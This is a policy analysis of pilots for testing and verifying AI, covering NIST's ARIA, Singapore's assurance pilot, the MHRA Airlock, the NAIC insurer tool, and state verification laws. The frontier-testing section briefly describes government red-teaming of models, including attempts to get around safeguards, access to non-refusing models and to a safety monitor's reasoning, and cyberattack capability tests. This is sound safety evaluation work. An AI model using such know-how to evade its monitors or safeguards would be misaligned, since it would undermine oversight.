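The FDA warned manufacturers in *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (February 2024) that a growing number of the laboratories they hired were producing data that were fabricated, copied from other applications or otherwise unreliable. These included numerous laboratories in China and India. The FDA had been unable to authorise devices whose applications contained such data, which hurt manufacturers and delayed patients' access to the devices.

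The FDA encouraged manufacturers to use ASCA laboratories but told them that this was no substitute for verifying all test results themselves before submitting them. This is awkward for an accreditation scheme, because the FDA itself accepts an ASCA laboratory's methods largely on trust.

Lawyers and consultants who advise the industry found the warning unhelpful. Lenz and Mullen (2024) complained in *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?* that it did not describe the fraud in a way that would help manufacturers identify a bad laboratory. They also pointed out that companies of all sizes hire laboratories because they struggle to maintain the facilities and expertise for such testing themselves.

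Their objection is strongest for copied data. Suppose a laboratory weighs ten guinea pigs to the nearest gram. The manufacturer sees ten plausible weights and has no reason to doubt them. If the same ten weights appear in the same order in another company's application, somebody has almost certainly copied them. With 50 equally likely values for each weight, the odds of a complete match by chance are about one in 100 quadrillion. But only someone who holds both applications, usually the FDA, can see the match. The agency conceded that manufacturers might not be able to tell when data had been copied, but still expected them to notice results that were obviously impossible or improbable.

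The FDA has since named three Chinese laboratories. Its *Notifications on Data Integrity* states that each had, in several instances, copied results from another study or submitted false or otherwise invalid data. The agency now rejects all study data from the three laboratories until they deal with the problem.

In September 2024, the FDA sent warning letters to two of the laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, over poor oversight and violations of animal care rules. These were signs of a badly run laboratory, but the agency had to analyse the data to establish that results had been faked. It sent its findings to Mid-Link on 30 December 2024, received a reply a month later, and wrote on 26 February that the laboratory had copied or falsified results or created otherwise invalid data (FDA, 2025).

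The third case took longer, with more than ten months between the inspection and the FDA's conclusion. FDA inspectors visited CCIC Huatongwei in January 2025, and the agency sent a warning letter that June (FDA, *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd*, 2025). The FDA sent the laboratory its data analysis in October. The laboratory replied on 28 November, and the FDA then reached the same conclusion as it had about Mid-Link.

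Rejecting everything from a laboratory is a strong deterrent, and it saves the FDA from working out which of its studies are genuine. It also punishes manufacturers that hired the laboratory in good faith and may have to pay for new tests. While the FDA investigates, more manufacturers can hire the laboratory and end up in the same position. The FDA can't avoid all of this delay, because a laboratory that could lose its American business should have a chance to reply.

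These cases also expose a weakness in ASCA's design. The scheme saves reviewers time by replacing full test reports with summaries, but a summary may leave out the individual measurements that would reveal copying. The FDA could preserve most of that time saving by requiring laboratories to file the complete data electronically and using software to search for duplicates. Reviewers would read only the summary unless the software found a match. This would not catch a laboratory that invented new numbers for every study, so the FDA would still need to have some devices retested.

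## What public pilots of AI testing have produced so far

AI testers have few methods as settled as those for testing the adhesive on a heart monitor, where a laboratory follows a published method and usually knows what result would count as a failure. Since 2024, several public bodies have run pilots to work out how to test AI systems or how to question the companies that use them. Most of these pilots examined applications, such as a chatbot that plans meals, rather than the general-purpose models underneath. Separately, two government institutes test the most capable models under voluntary agreements with developers.

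### ARIA: testing the same chatbots in three ways

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and has no power to approve or ban AI products. In its pilot, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), NIST explored how to measure what an application does when people use it. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three kinds of test. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave, and field testing examines ordinary use.

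*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Each application did one or more of three harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. A TV chatbot had to discuss a series without spoiling the plot, as a proxy for withholding private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect the user's diet, as a proxy for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid inventing facts.

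The proxies made it safe to invite attacks, but they limit what can be concluded from the results. A developer probably works much harder to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for a biological weapon than from revealing the ending of a sitcom, so a chatbot that reveals the ending may still refuse to give the instructions.

Model testing used a short list of fixed prompts. The meal planner got eight, including a request for burgers for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers could try whatever they liked, such as asking the travel planner for driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned their own meals and trips, then filled in a questionnaire.

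An application broke its rules if it released something it should have withheld, or withheld something it should have released. Without the second condition, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Figures from NIST (2025) show that even these simple tasks are hard to judge. Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations, and four of them made 964 judgements about risk. Asked whether the application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In the other 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question unnecessary or impossible to settle. Violations therefore made up 29% of the definite answers, compared with 18% in a smaller "calibrated" set of 267 judgements that NIST also published. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, but a verifier that allowed a violation rate of up to 20% would have reached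 opposite verdicts from them.

NIST combined the answers into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. In the published results for one meal planner, annotators' answers to five questions about the fixed prompts scored 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. For red teaming, the annotators' score of 3.74 and the testers' own score of 3.05 average about 3.39. A similar calculation gave 2.80 for field testing. The overall score was 6.30, the highest of the three.

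| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because they did different tasks. But each of the three scored worst on a different kind of test. A tester who used only fixed prompts would have found almost nothing wrong with the travel planner. These results are ARIA's best evidence for combining the tests, but they are weak evidence because the questions were not identical across tests and the scores have no margins of error.

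Taking the highest score as the overall score stops a good result from hiding a bad one. An average would have given the meal planner a lower score of 4.16. However, random error pushes the overall score up, because a test that comes out too high by chance is more likely to set it. Adding a fourth kind of test could raise the overall score but never lower it.

NIST also chose which questions would count toward the score only after testing had finished. There is no sign that it picked them to get a particular result, but a verifier that chose this late when testing a paying customer's product would invite suspicion. NIST says future evaluations can make this choice at the design stage, and it is working on ways to weight the questions and measure uncertainty.

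GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is meant to inform later standards and is not a certification programme, and the pilot gave no application a pass or a fail. Its main result is a procedure that others can use, and NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. Because the pilot tested applications only in NIST's own environment, it can't show whether a low score predicts fewer problems in everyday use.

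### Singapore: matching companies with testing firms

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is a closer model for independent verification than ARIA because it used commercial testers, while ARIA used its own. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025 to find out what to test in generative AI applications and how.

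The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. The pilot covered ten industries, according to the foundation's summary of an *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

The pilot tested applications because most existing work had concentrated on the safety of the underlying models. The same model can be acceptable in one product and dangerous in another. A shop may tolerate a chatbot that gets 2% of its answers wrong, but a hospital that uses it to check drug doses can't. An application can also fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, the model may answer perfectly from the documents it receives while the company's search system keeps sending it last year's price list.

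The organisers published their findings and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, about three months after launch. They found that testing still needs human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results (EDB, *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*). A state that wants verifiers to assess many systems should therefore budget for specialists as well as software.

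The pilot led quickly to further work. IMDA drafted a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines on the risks of hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to deliberate attack. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* says the findings would also feed into its open-source testing tools. A successor scheme, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), opened on 7 July 2025 and continues to match companies with testers.

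A company can use this guidance straight away, but before relying on the testing firms, a regulator would need to know whether two firms would reach the same verdict on one product. The pilot was not set up to show this, because it had about as many firms as applications. If the organisers had given three of the applications to a second firm that had not seen the first firm's results, the repeat tests would have exposed gross disagreement, though not small differences.

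The participants had also already decided to deploy their applications and let outsiders examine them. They were probably more careful than average, so the case studies are a better guide to how testing works than to how often AI applications fail.

### The AI Airlock: medical AI under old device rules

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has device rules that assume products change little, the same difficulty that led the FDA to try Pre-Cert. It set up the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, to find out where those rules are unclear for medical AI and what might replace them.

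The first phase ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and had 36 applicants, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). The MHRA announced the five products it had selected and stressed that selection was not approval. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers four of the five. For the second phase, which began in April 2025, the agency chose seven candidates from 51 applicants.

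The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) groups the work around three problems. One is intended purpose, which determines whether software counts as a medical device. TORTUS, for example, listens to a consultation and writes notes. Recording that a patient has chest pain is clerical work, but if the software also suggests a diagnostic code, it may influence the doctor's decision. The MHRA wanted to define where that change happens. It looked for a similar line with the health company Numan, whose conversational weight-loss product could drift from wellness support into medical use.

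The second problem is how to handle updates. A manufacturer can write a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will manage them. This could spare companies Upstart's choice between waiting for a regulator to review each new version and leaving the scheme. NHS England brought to the pilot a tool that summarises patients' records at discharge, to explore how a shared data platform could support such a plan and monitor the tool in use. The third problem is how to measure the performance of AI that analyses diagnostic tests.

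Some candidates worked in several test environments, while others, including Numan, took part only in simulations. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a simulation workshop as a focused roundtable discussion. Experts in such a discussion can discover that they interpret a rule differently, which is useful to know before writing guidance, but they can't find out how often a device makes a mistake.

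The second phase found that products built on large language models can begin to do things outside their intended purpose if they lack active guardrails. It also found that controlled tests do not reproduce real use well enough, so manufacturers should plan from the start how they will monitor a product after sale. The report warns against treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard, because people may check a system less closely once they get used to it being right.

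Another finding is that statistical tests can detect changes in performance that don't matter to patients and miss changes that do. Suppose a tool normally reads 95% of scans correctly. A company with 100,000 scans could detect a fall to 94.7%, which might make no difference to patients' care. A hospital that checked 50 scans could easily miss a fall to 90%, which would double the error rate. The MHRA therefore wants manufacturers to choose thresholds for performance changes that are both clinically meaningful and large enough to detect.

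The report is not formal guidance, but these points should help whoever writes it. The report recommends that the MHRA write guidance on planned changes, on when software counts as a device, and on how to measure AI diagnostics. An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were highly satisfied with the process. Their most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn its insights into clearer guidance.

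The programme continued anyway. The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, and applications for a separate Airlock on AI in mental health opened on 23 November, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*. This looks a little like the FAA's habit of following one drone programme with another, but the MHRA has a stronger case for continuing. It says it will tie the third phase's outputs to specific actions, and a National Commission is using the Airlock's evidence to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. If the Airlock's findings turn into guidance, the second phase will have served its purpose. The agency acknowledged in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that its tests were only a snapshot of the validation manufacturers have to do.

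### Twelve states question insurers about AI

The American insurance pilot was more like an ordinary inspection than a laboratory test. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, had drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool with four sets of questions. Exhibit A covers how much AI an insurer uses and for what, Exhibit B covers how the insurer governs it, Exhibit C covers the details of high-risk systems, and Exhibit D covers the data behind them.

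Twelve states began trying the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026. Regulators mainly wanted to know whether the tool helps insurers explain how they govern AI and helps regulators understand what insurers do with it (Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*). In December 2025, regulators expected ten insurers to take part (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*).

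In most pilots of emerging technology oversight, the organizers have to persuade companies to join. Insurance regulators, however, can already examine insurers, and the law firm Foley warned in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that participation could be mandatory in some states. This authority removes much of the selection effect of relying on volunteers, though the regulators still chose which companies to question.

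The states ran the trial in different ways. By 1 June, at least one had reached Exhibit C while others had not sent out any questions, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). Some used the tool in examinations they had already planned, others sent it as a stand-alone questionnaire, and all could change or add questions, according to later minutes from NAIC (2026). These differences help to find questions that companies misunderstand, but they make the answers much less useful for comparing insurers.

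The pilot found badly worded questions. The old version did not always make clear whether questions covered AI systems or AI models, so if two insurers each had a claims system containing three models, one might report one item and the other three. The new draft separates systems from models. It also counts generalised linear models, a family of statistical models common in insurance pricing, separately from generative and agentic AI. Under a single count, an insurer with 40 conventional pricing formulas could look like a heavier user of AI than one that lets an AI agent pay claims.

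NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which uses the tool's new name, lists many other changes, including an explicit request for an inventory of models. The governance exhibit has new questions about whether the company can explain its models' decisions and how it oversees models from outside suppliers. The draft defines "direct consumer impact" and "material financial impact" but sets no threshold for reporting them. The regulator can set one or ask the company to state the one it used.

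Some of these changes address industry complaints. A trade association for mutual insurers had asked for clearer definitions and a narrower scope. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer on an NAIC panel, relayed companies' doubts that one tool could serve both financial examinations and consumer protection. The new draft is still a single document, but it includes instructions for regulators to trim it for narrower inquiries.

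All the evidence the tool collects comes from the insurer, which reports who validated a model and how. The regulator does not test the model. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, told the commissioners in August that two companies could have the same AI policy and very different governance in practice. Imsirovic suggested looking for cases in which a person challenged or changed an AI system's result. A year's record of such cases is harder for an insurer to produce than a good policy. Imsirovic also called a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any action weak evidence.

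The timetable was also tight. The August draft used feedback received by the start of that month, two months before the pilot was due to end. Regulators planned a second draft in October, with 14 days for comments, and a decision on adoption at their November meeting. The NAIC warned that some states might not finish by 30 September, so the commissioners might have to vote before hearing from all twelve. The NAIC expects later findings to inform future versions. That is reasonable for a questionnaire, which regulators can revise easily, but it would be much riskier for a rule that exempted companies from liability.

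California, one of the twelve states, began its own survey in November of how insurers use and govern AI. Responses are due on 30 December and will help the state decide whether consumers need more safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The NAIC pilot could not have settled that question because its sample of companies was chosen to test whether regulators' questions were clear, and such a sample can't describe the whole market.

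### Testing frontier models by agreement

Governments also test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main public testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Neither began as a regulator with the power to block a release, and both have relied on developers for access to models. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

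The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. They published a joint report about four weeks after the release. Anthropic could have acted on the findings earlier, but customers could use the model before they could read the report.

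Deeper access has produced more specific findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given AISI versions of its models that do not refuse harmful requests, along with access to the reasoning of its safety monitor. Testers can then check whether a model can do something dangerous and, separately, whether the safeguards would stop it. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

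In those cases testing led to repairs, but the company still decided whether to release. The account also comes from OpenAI, which chose to admit the testers and publicise the results. A developer with worse results could decline to do either. The FDA had the same problem with Pre-Cert because it could not make companies disclose more than the law required.

The institutes' research can also reach regulators less directly. Imsirovic told the insurance commissioners about an AISI experiment in which models attempted multistep cyberattacks. When testers raised the limit on the text a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), performance improved by 59%, with no change to the model. A verifier that tested with the lower limit could call a model safe, and a customer who paid for ten times as much computing might then get a more dangerous result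 from it. Verifiers therefore need to report the computing budget and tools they used with any verdict.

Imsirovic also described AISI's study with the Bank of England, which covered more than 177,000 tools for AI agents. Tools that change something in an outside system, such as editing a file, rose from about a quarter of usage to 65% over 16 months. The number of servers that can execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in one year. These figures measure opportunities for harm, not actual harm, but they give a financial regulator a reason to ask what an insurer's AI agents are allowed to do.

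### The sandboxes required by the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the EU has since pushed it back. A company that joins gets advice from the authorities and, if it follows that advice in good faith, protection from administrative fines under the Act. It leaves with a report it can use to show that its product complies. Other companies and regulators could also learn from these reports, but a company may not want its difficulties published.

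Spain set the rules for a trial of the EU AI Act by royal decree in November 2023, before the Act was final, and selected 12 high-risk AI systems for it in 2025. Participants worked out how to apply the Act's requirements to their own products and assessed their own compliance, and the Spanish authorities used the experience to write practical guides. This is sensible preparation for a law that companies will have to follow. But the EU had already chosen the requirements, so the trial could show how to meet them but not whether meeting them makes a system safer.

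If the law requires a recruitment tool to have "appropriate" human oversight, its maker has to decide whether one person may review 20 applications an hour or 200. A worked example from another company could save the maker months of argument, but finding out at what speed reviewers stop noticing the tool's mistakes would take a different study.

### Methods, advice and evidence for rules

| Programme | Test method that others can reuse | Evidence for a rule |
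|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Yes, with a planning manual | None sought |
| Singapore's pilot | Partly, for four risks | Little, since its guidelines are voluntary |
| AI Airlock | No common method | Reasons to write guidance, but few settled limits |
| Insurance pilot | A questionnaire | Good evidence on what to ask insurers |
| UK and US institutes | Partly, including AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect | Findings about particular models and risks |
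| Spain's sandbox | Guides to compliance | Practical experience with rules already adopted |

The insurance pilot came closest to producing usable regulatory knowledge, even though it did the least technical testing. Its evidence was modest, but the commissioners had a draft they intended to adopt, a meeting at which to vote on it, and a way to revise its wording in response to complaints. ARIA arguably did much more to advance AI measurement, but no regulator had committed to act on a CoRIx score, and NIST had not said what score would be too high.

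The Airlock and the Spanish trial mostly produced advice, which is easy to undervalue. A small company that learns early that its note-taking software counts as a medical device may avoid an expensive mistake. But advice helps only if it is correct, and neither programme was designed to check that by comparing companies that followed the advice with similar ones that did not.

None of the four pilots set out to measure how often a tester passes an unsafe system or fails a safe one, which is understandable because they were still working out what to test. A state that gives legal weight to a verifier's approval will need those error rates, and none of these pilots can provide them.

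## State programmes for independent AI verification

In 2026 several US states took steps towards having outside experts assess AI, although nobody had yet measured how often such experts approve an unsafe system. Connecticut set up a pilot, California created a voluntary scheme for recognising assessors, and Virginia ordered a study. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire auditors.

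Connecticut, California and Virginia base their laws on the independent verification organization (IVO), an outside body that a government approves or designates to assess AI models or systems.

### The idea behind IVOs

A company that sells a companion chatbot might fear a lawsuit if the chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. It could hire a state-approved independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess that risk. The IVO would test how the chatbot answers people who mention suicide and compare the results with a target. If the chatbot met the target, the company could advertise the result and, if sued, show the verification to the court.

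Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, says the state sets safety goals and a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs) assesses whether products meet them. Companies choose whether to take part.

The model draws on the idea of "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has advocated for years. In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Competition should lead the regulators to find cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes, while the government removes regulators that fail to achieve them.

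That argument works only if companies must choose a regulator and the government holds every regulator to the same outcomes. Connecticut and California have made verification voluntary, and Connecticut lets each IVO propose its own targets. These changes probably made the laws easier to pass, but they weaken the case for competition, because a company that finds every verifier too strict can choose not to use one.

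### Why supporters want it

Supporters mainly argue that AI changes faster than governments can write rules for it. If a legislature put a test into law in 2026, developers might have moved on to a different kind of system by the time the law took effect, whereas an IVO can revise its tests whenever it needs to. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill, quotes the Alliance for Secure AI making this argument. Governments also find it hard to hire enough people who can test advanced models.

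Verification could help careful companies too. A hospital with no AI specialists can't easily tell a well-tested product from a badly tested one, so the developer that spent more on safety may get no reward for it. A trustworthy seal would help the hospital tell them apart.

Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed rules that courts and regulators already know. This weakens the comparison supporters often make between IVOs and financial auditors, as in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that experts disagree about which risks matter most, and that it is hard to build tests that measure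 what assessors intend.

The supporters' best reply is that standards are unlikely to develop until auditors have work to do. The AI developer Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn what a testing regime should look like was to build a prototype and collect evidence about it. That is a good argument for a pilot that collects such evidence.

### The shrinking shield against lawsuits

Fathom was the sponsor (in California, the outside group behind a bill) of the state's SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original version offered companies a large reward for having a private body certify their AI products. Nobody could win damages for an injury or property damage caused by a certified product unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

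The committee imagined a company that runs self-driving vehicles on certified software. The company notices serious safety problems but keeps the vehicles on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the software's developer. The committee also pointed out that a company with this protection would be better off not looking for dangers, since its findings might later be evidence of intent.

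Lawyers for injured consumers argued that the shield was unnecessary. A court can already hear evidence that a company met a safety standard, and can give that evidence more weight if the standard is good. This was probably the critics' strongest point, because it applies even if the verifiers are excellent.

The bill's author agreed to weaken the complete defence in stages. It first became a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Under the final law, an audit of a system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

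These changes largely answer the objection, but they also remove most of the legal reason to take part. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of facing a $10 million lawsuit that it would lose 30% of the time. Its expected loss is $300,000 a year. If verification provided a complete defence, it would save the developer all of that. If verification only served as evidence and cut the chance of losing to 25%, it would save $50,000 a year.

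Verification could easily cost more than that. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. A routine assessment may be much cheaper, but that figure excludes salaries. Developers will therefore need some other reason to join, such as demand from customers or insurers.

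### What the seal might hide

If the main benefit is commercial, companies have a strong incentive to advertise their verification, and the public may take it for a guarantee. Upstart's use of the phrase "According to the CFPB" shows how quickly this can happen. An IVO verifies a product only against particular risks, and few people will read which risks a certificate covers. A chatbot could pass a test on self-harm and still disclose its users' medical histories.

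In California, the state agency in charge must announce on its website that publishing its criteria does not amount to endorsing any AI system. This disclaimer is better than nothing, but most customers will see the company's advertisement and never visit the agency's website. Connecticut's act has no specific provision on advertising, but it does require companies to take part in a way that is transparent to the public. The state could use this requirement to make companies list on every seal the risks it covers.

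An audit can also be too narrow to fix the underlying problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change much of what employers did. The Center warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

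### Will verifiers compete by being lenient?

The Senate committee also feared a "race to the bottom", in which verifiers lower their standards to win customers. Device laboratories face the same conflict of interest when manufacturers choose them. California lets an IVO accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses but forbids fees that depend on the result. This prevents the most blatant kind of bribe, but the IVO still has a reason to please the company that pays it.

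IVOs might also depend on developers for more than fees. OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave METR its $400,000 in computing credits for free. The credits may well have had no effect on how critical METR was, but it could hardly have run the same investigation if OpenAI had refused to provide them. California must consider whether an applicant has any "operational" dependence on the companies it assesses, and will have to decide whether free credits count.

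Some critics would change who pays evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Anthropic has suggested government money or a pooled fund, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. Neither Connecticut nor California has set up anything of this kind.

The people who promote verification often have a stake in it. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, Fathom hoped to become a certifier, and one group of opponents doubted whether anyone else in the country would qualify. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations. In connection with a White House AI deal, Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if governments insisted on accreditation. These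 interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason to have someone without a stake judge whether the proposals work.

### Connecticut's pilot, clause by clause

Connecticut's pilot is in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). Both chambers passed the bill, HB 5222, on 5 May 2026, and it received its act number on 19 May, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy* (2026). UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) also lists the bill under that number. Some accounts still cite SB 5. That bill contained an earlier version of the pilot, which HB 5222 repealed and replaced, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026).

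The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run the pilot and may approve up to five IVOs. It has to do so "within available appropriations", so the act guarantees no money for specialists who could judge an IVO's methods.

Under the act, applicants propose the safety goals, although Fathom says the state sets them. For each risk it wants to cover, an applicant must define an acceptable level, choose measurable indicators, set targets for them and explain what data the targets are based on. It must also describe how it will check that verified models keep meeting the targets. This is more than the FDA required in Pre-Cert, which had no pass mark after three years.

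Five IVOs could each set a different pass mark. One might accept ten harmful replies in every 10,000 test conversations about suicide, and another only one. A chatbot that gave five would pass the first IVO's test and fail the second's, so its maker would have a reason to hire the first. The department can turn down an applicant with lax targets, but the act sets no minimum standard and provides no method for choosing between applicants.

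Letting applicants propose the targets makes some sense in a pilot, because nobody knows yet which measures will work. But the department decides the form of the IVOs' annual reports, so it could reduce the problem by requiring every IVO to report a few of the same figures alongside its own.

A company can use its verification as evidence in court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. The company can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

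These limits protect the public well, but a company can't use verification to defend against a claim that is purely about privacy, even though the pilot covers data privacy harms. An IVO that specialises in privacy would therefore have less to offer its customers. The act also doesn't address evidence that a model failed. A cautious developer might decide that it is safer never to be tested, for fear that a plaintiff would obtain a bad result.

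**Changes to a model.** Each IVO needs procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change to its training data, intended use or deployment setting. New versions usually involve new training data, so a developer that releases one every three months might need four reassessments a year. The act doesn't require the IVO to finish reassessing a new version before its release. This avoids the delay that led Upstart to give up its no-action letter, but customers could be using the new version while the seal still reflects tests of the old one.

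**Revocation.** The department's commissioner can suspend or remove an IVO that:

- uses an ineffective or misleading process
- breaks the pilot's conditions
- turns out not to be independent
- verified a model that went on to cause the kind of harm the IVO was meant to prevent, if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods
- should leave the pilot in the public interest

The condition about deficient methods is sensible, since even a good test will miss some dangerous models. But the commissioner has to hear about the harm first, and section 47 does not require developers to report incidents to the state. It also leaves unclear whether a company can still rely on its verification after its IVO has been removed.

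The commissioner gets no new power over the models. After the Cruise accident, California could take driverless cars off the road. If an IVO in Connecticut found that a model was dangerous, it could withdraw the verification, but the developer could keep selling the model unless another law prohibited it.

### Fifteen months to find out

Section 47 takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends 42 months later, on 31 March 2031. The act requires only one evaluation. The department must complete it and recommend legislation by 31 December 2028, 15 months after the section takes effect, and a policy institute at the University of Connecticut must report the results to the legislature a month later.

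Suppose the department spends the first three of those 15 months publishing an application form and collecting applications, and the next three choosing the IVOs. That brings it to April 2028. If the IVOs then need two months to sign up developers and four to assess the first models, the first verifications would arrive on 1 October 2028. The evaluators would have three months both to see how verified models perform and to write their evaluation.

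Even successful recruitment would not help the evaluators much. If each of the five IVOs verified four models by October, the evaluators could follow 20 models for three months. If 2% of such models cause a serious injury each year, the evaluators should expect 0.1 injuries in that time and would have a 90% chance of seeing none. If the true rate were twice as high, that chance would still be 82%, so they would learn almost nothing from seeing no injuries.

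Twenty models may also be optimistic, given how few submissions used the FDA's laboratory scheme during its pilot.

The annual reports may also arrive too late. An IVO approved in April 2028 might not have to submit its first report until April 2029, after the evaluation is over. But the act requires IVOs to share data with the department, so the department could ask for figures sooner.

A reasonable explanation for the early date is that the institute will report just after Connecticut's 2029 legislative session begins, which gives legislators time to fix or extend the pilot before it expires. Fifteen months is enough to learn whether IVOs apply, what they charge and whether developers are interested. But legislators may mistake these findings for proof that verification works and make the programme permanent, much as Congress did with the FDA's laboratory scheme. The act requires no second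 evaluation in the remaining 27 months, when better evidence should exist.

The choice of evaluators is better than in many earlier pilots. The department will judge its own programme, but the university institute chooses the criteria and methods and reports directly to the legislature. The act's suggested criteria include industry participation, economic growth, the effectiveness of the verification standards and whether the pilot met its targets, but not a comparison between verified and unverified models. The institute could add one, though developers outside the pilot would not have to give it any data.

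### California: a framework without a trial

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first law of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut's act came four months earlier. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Auditors who want their expertise in assessing risk recognized can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs).

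The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for removing them. It sets no date by which the agency must designate any IVOs, although Stan describes the 2028 date as a deadline for certifying them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

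The law neither requires companies to hire an IVO nor defines a passing result. California will recognise an assessor's competence and leave courts and customers to decide what the findings mean.

An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application. It doesn't have to include how many systems the IVO assessed, how many had serious problems or what happened to them afterwards, so the legislature may not learn from these reports whether verified systems are any safer.

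The agency's procedures for removing an IVO must cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Unlike in Connecticut, harm from a system the IVO had assessed is not in itself a ground for removal, though repeated cases would presumably cast doubt on the IVO's competence.

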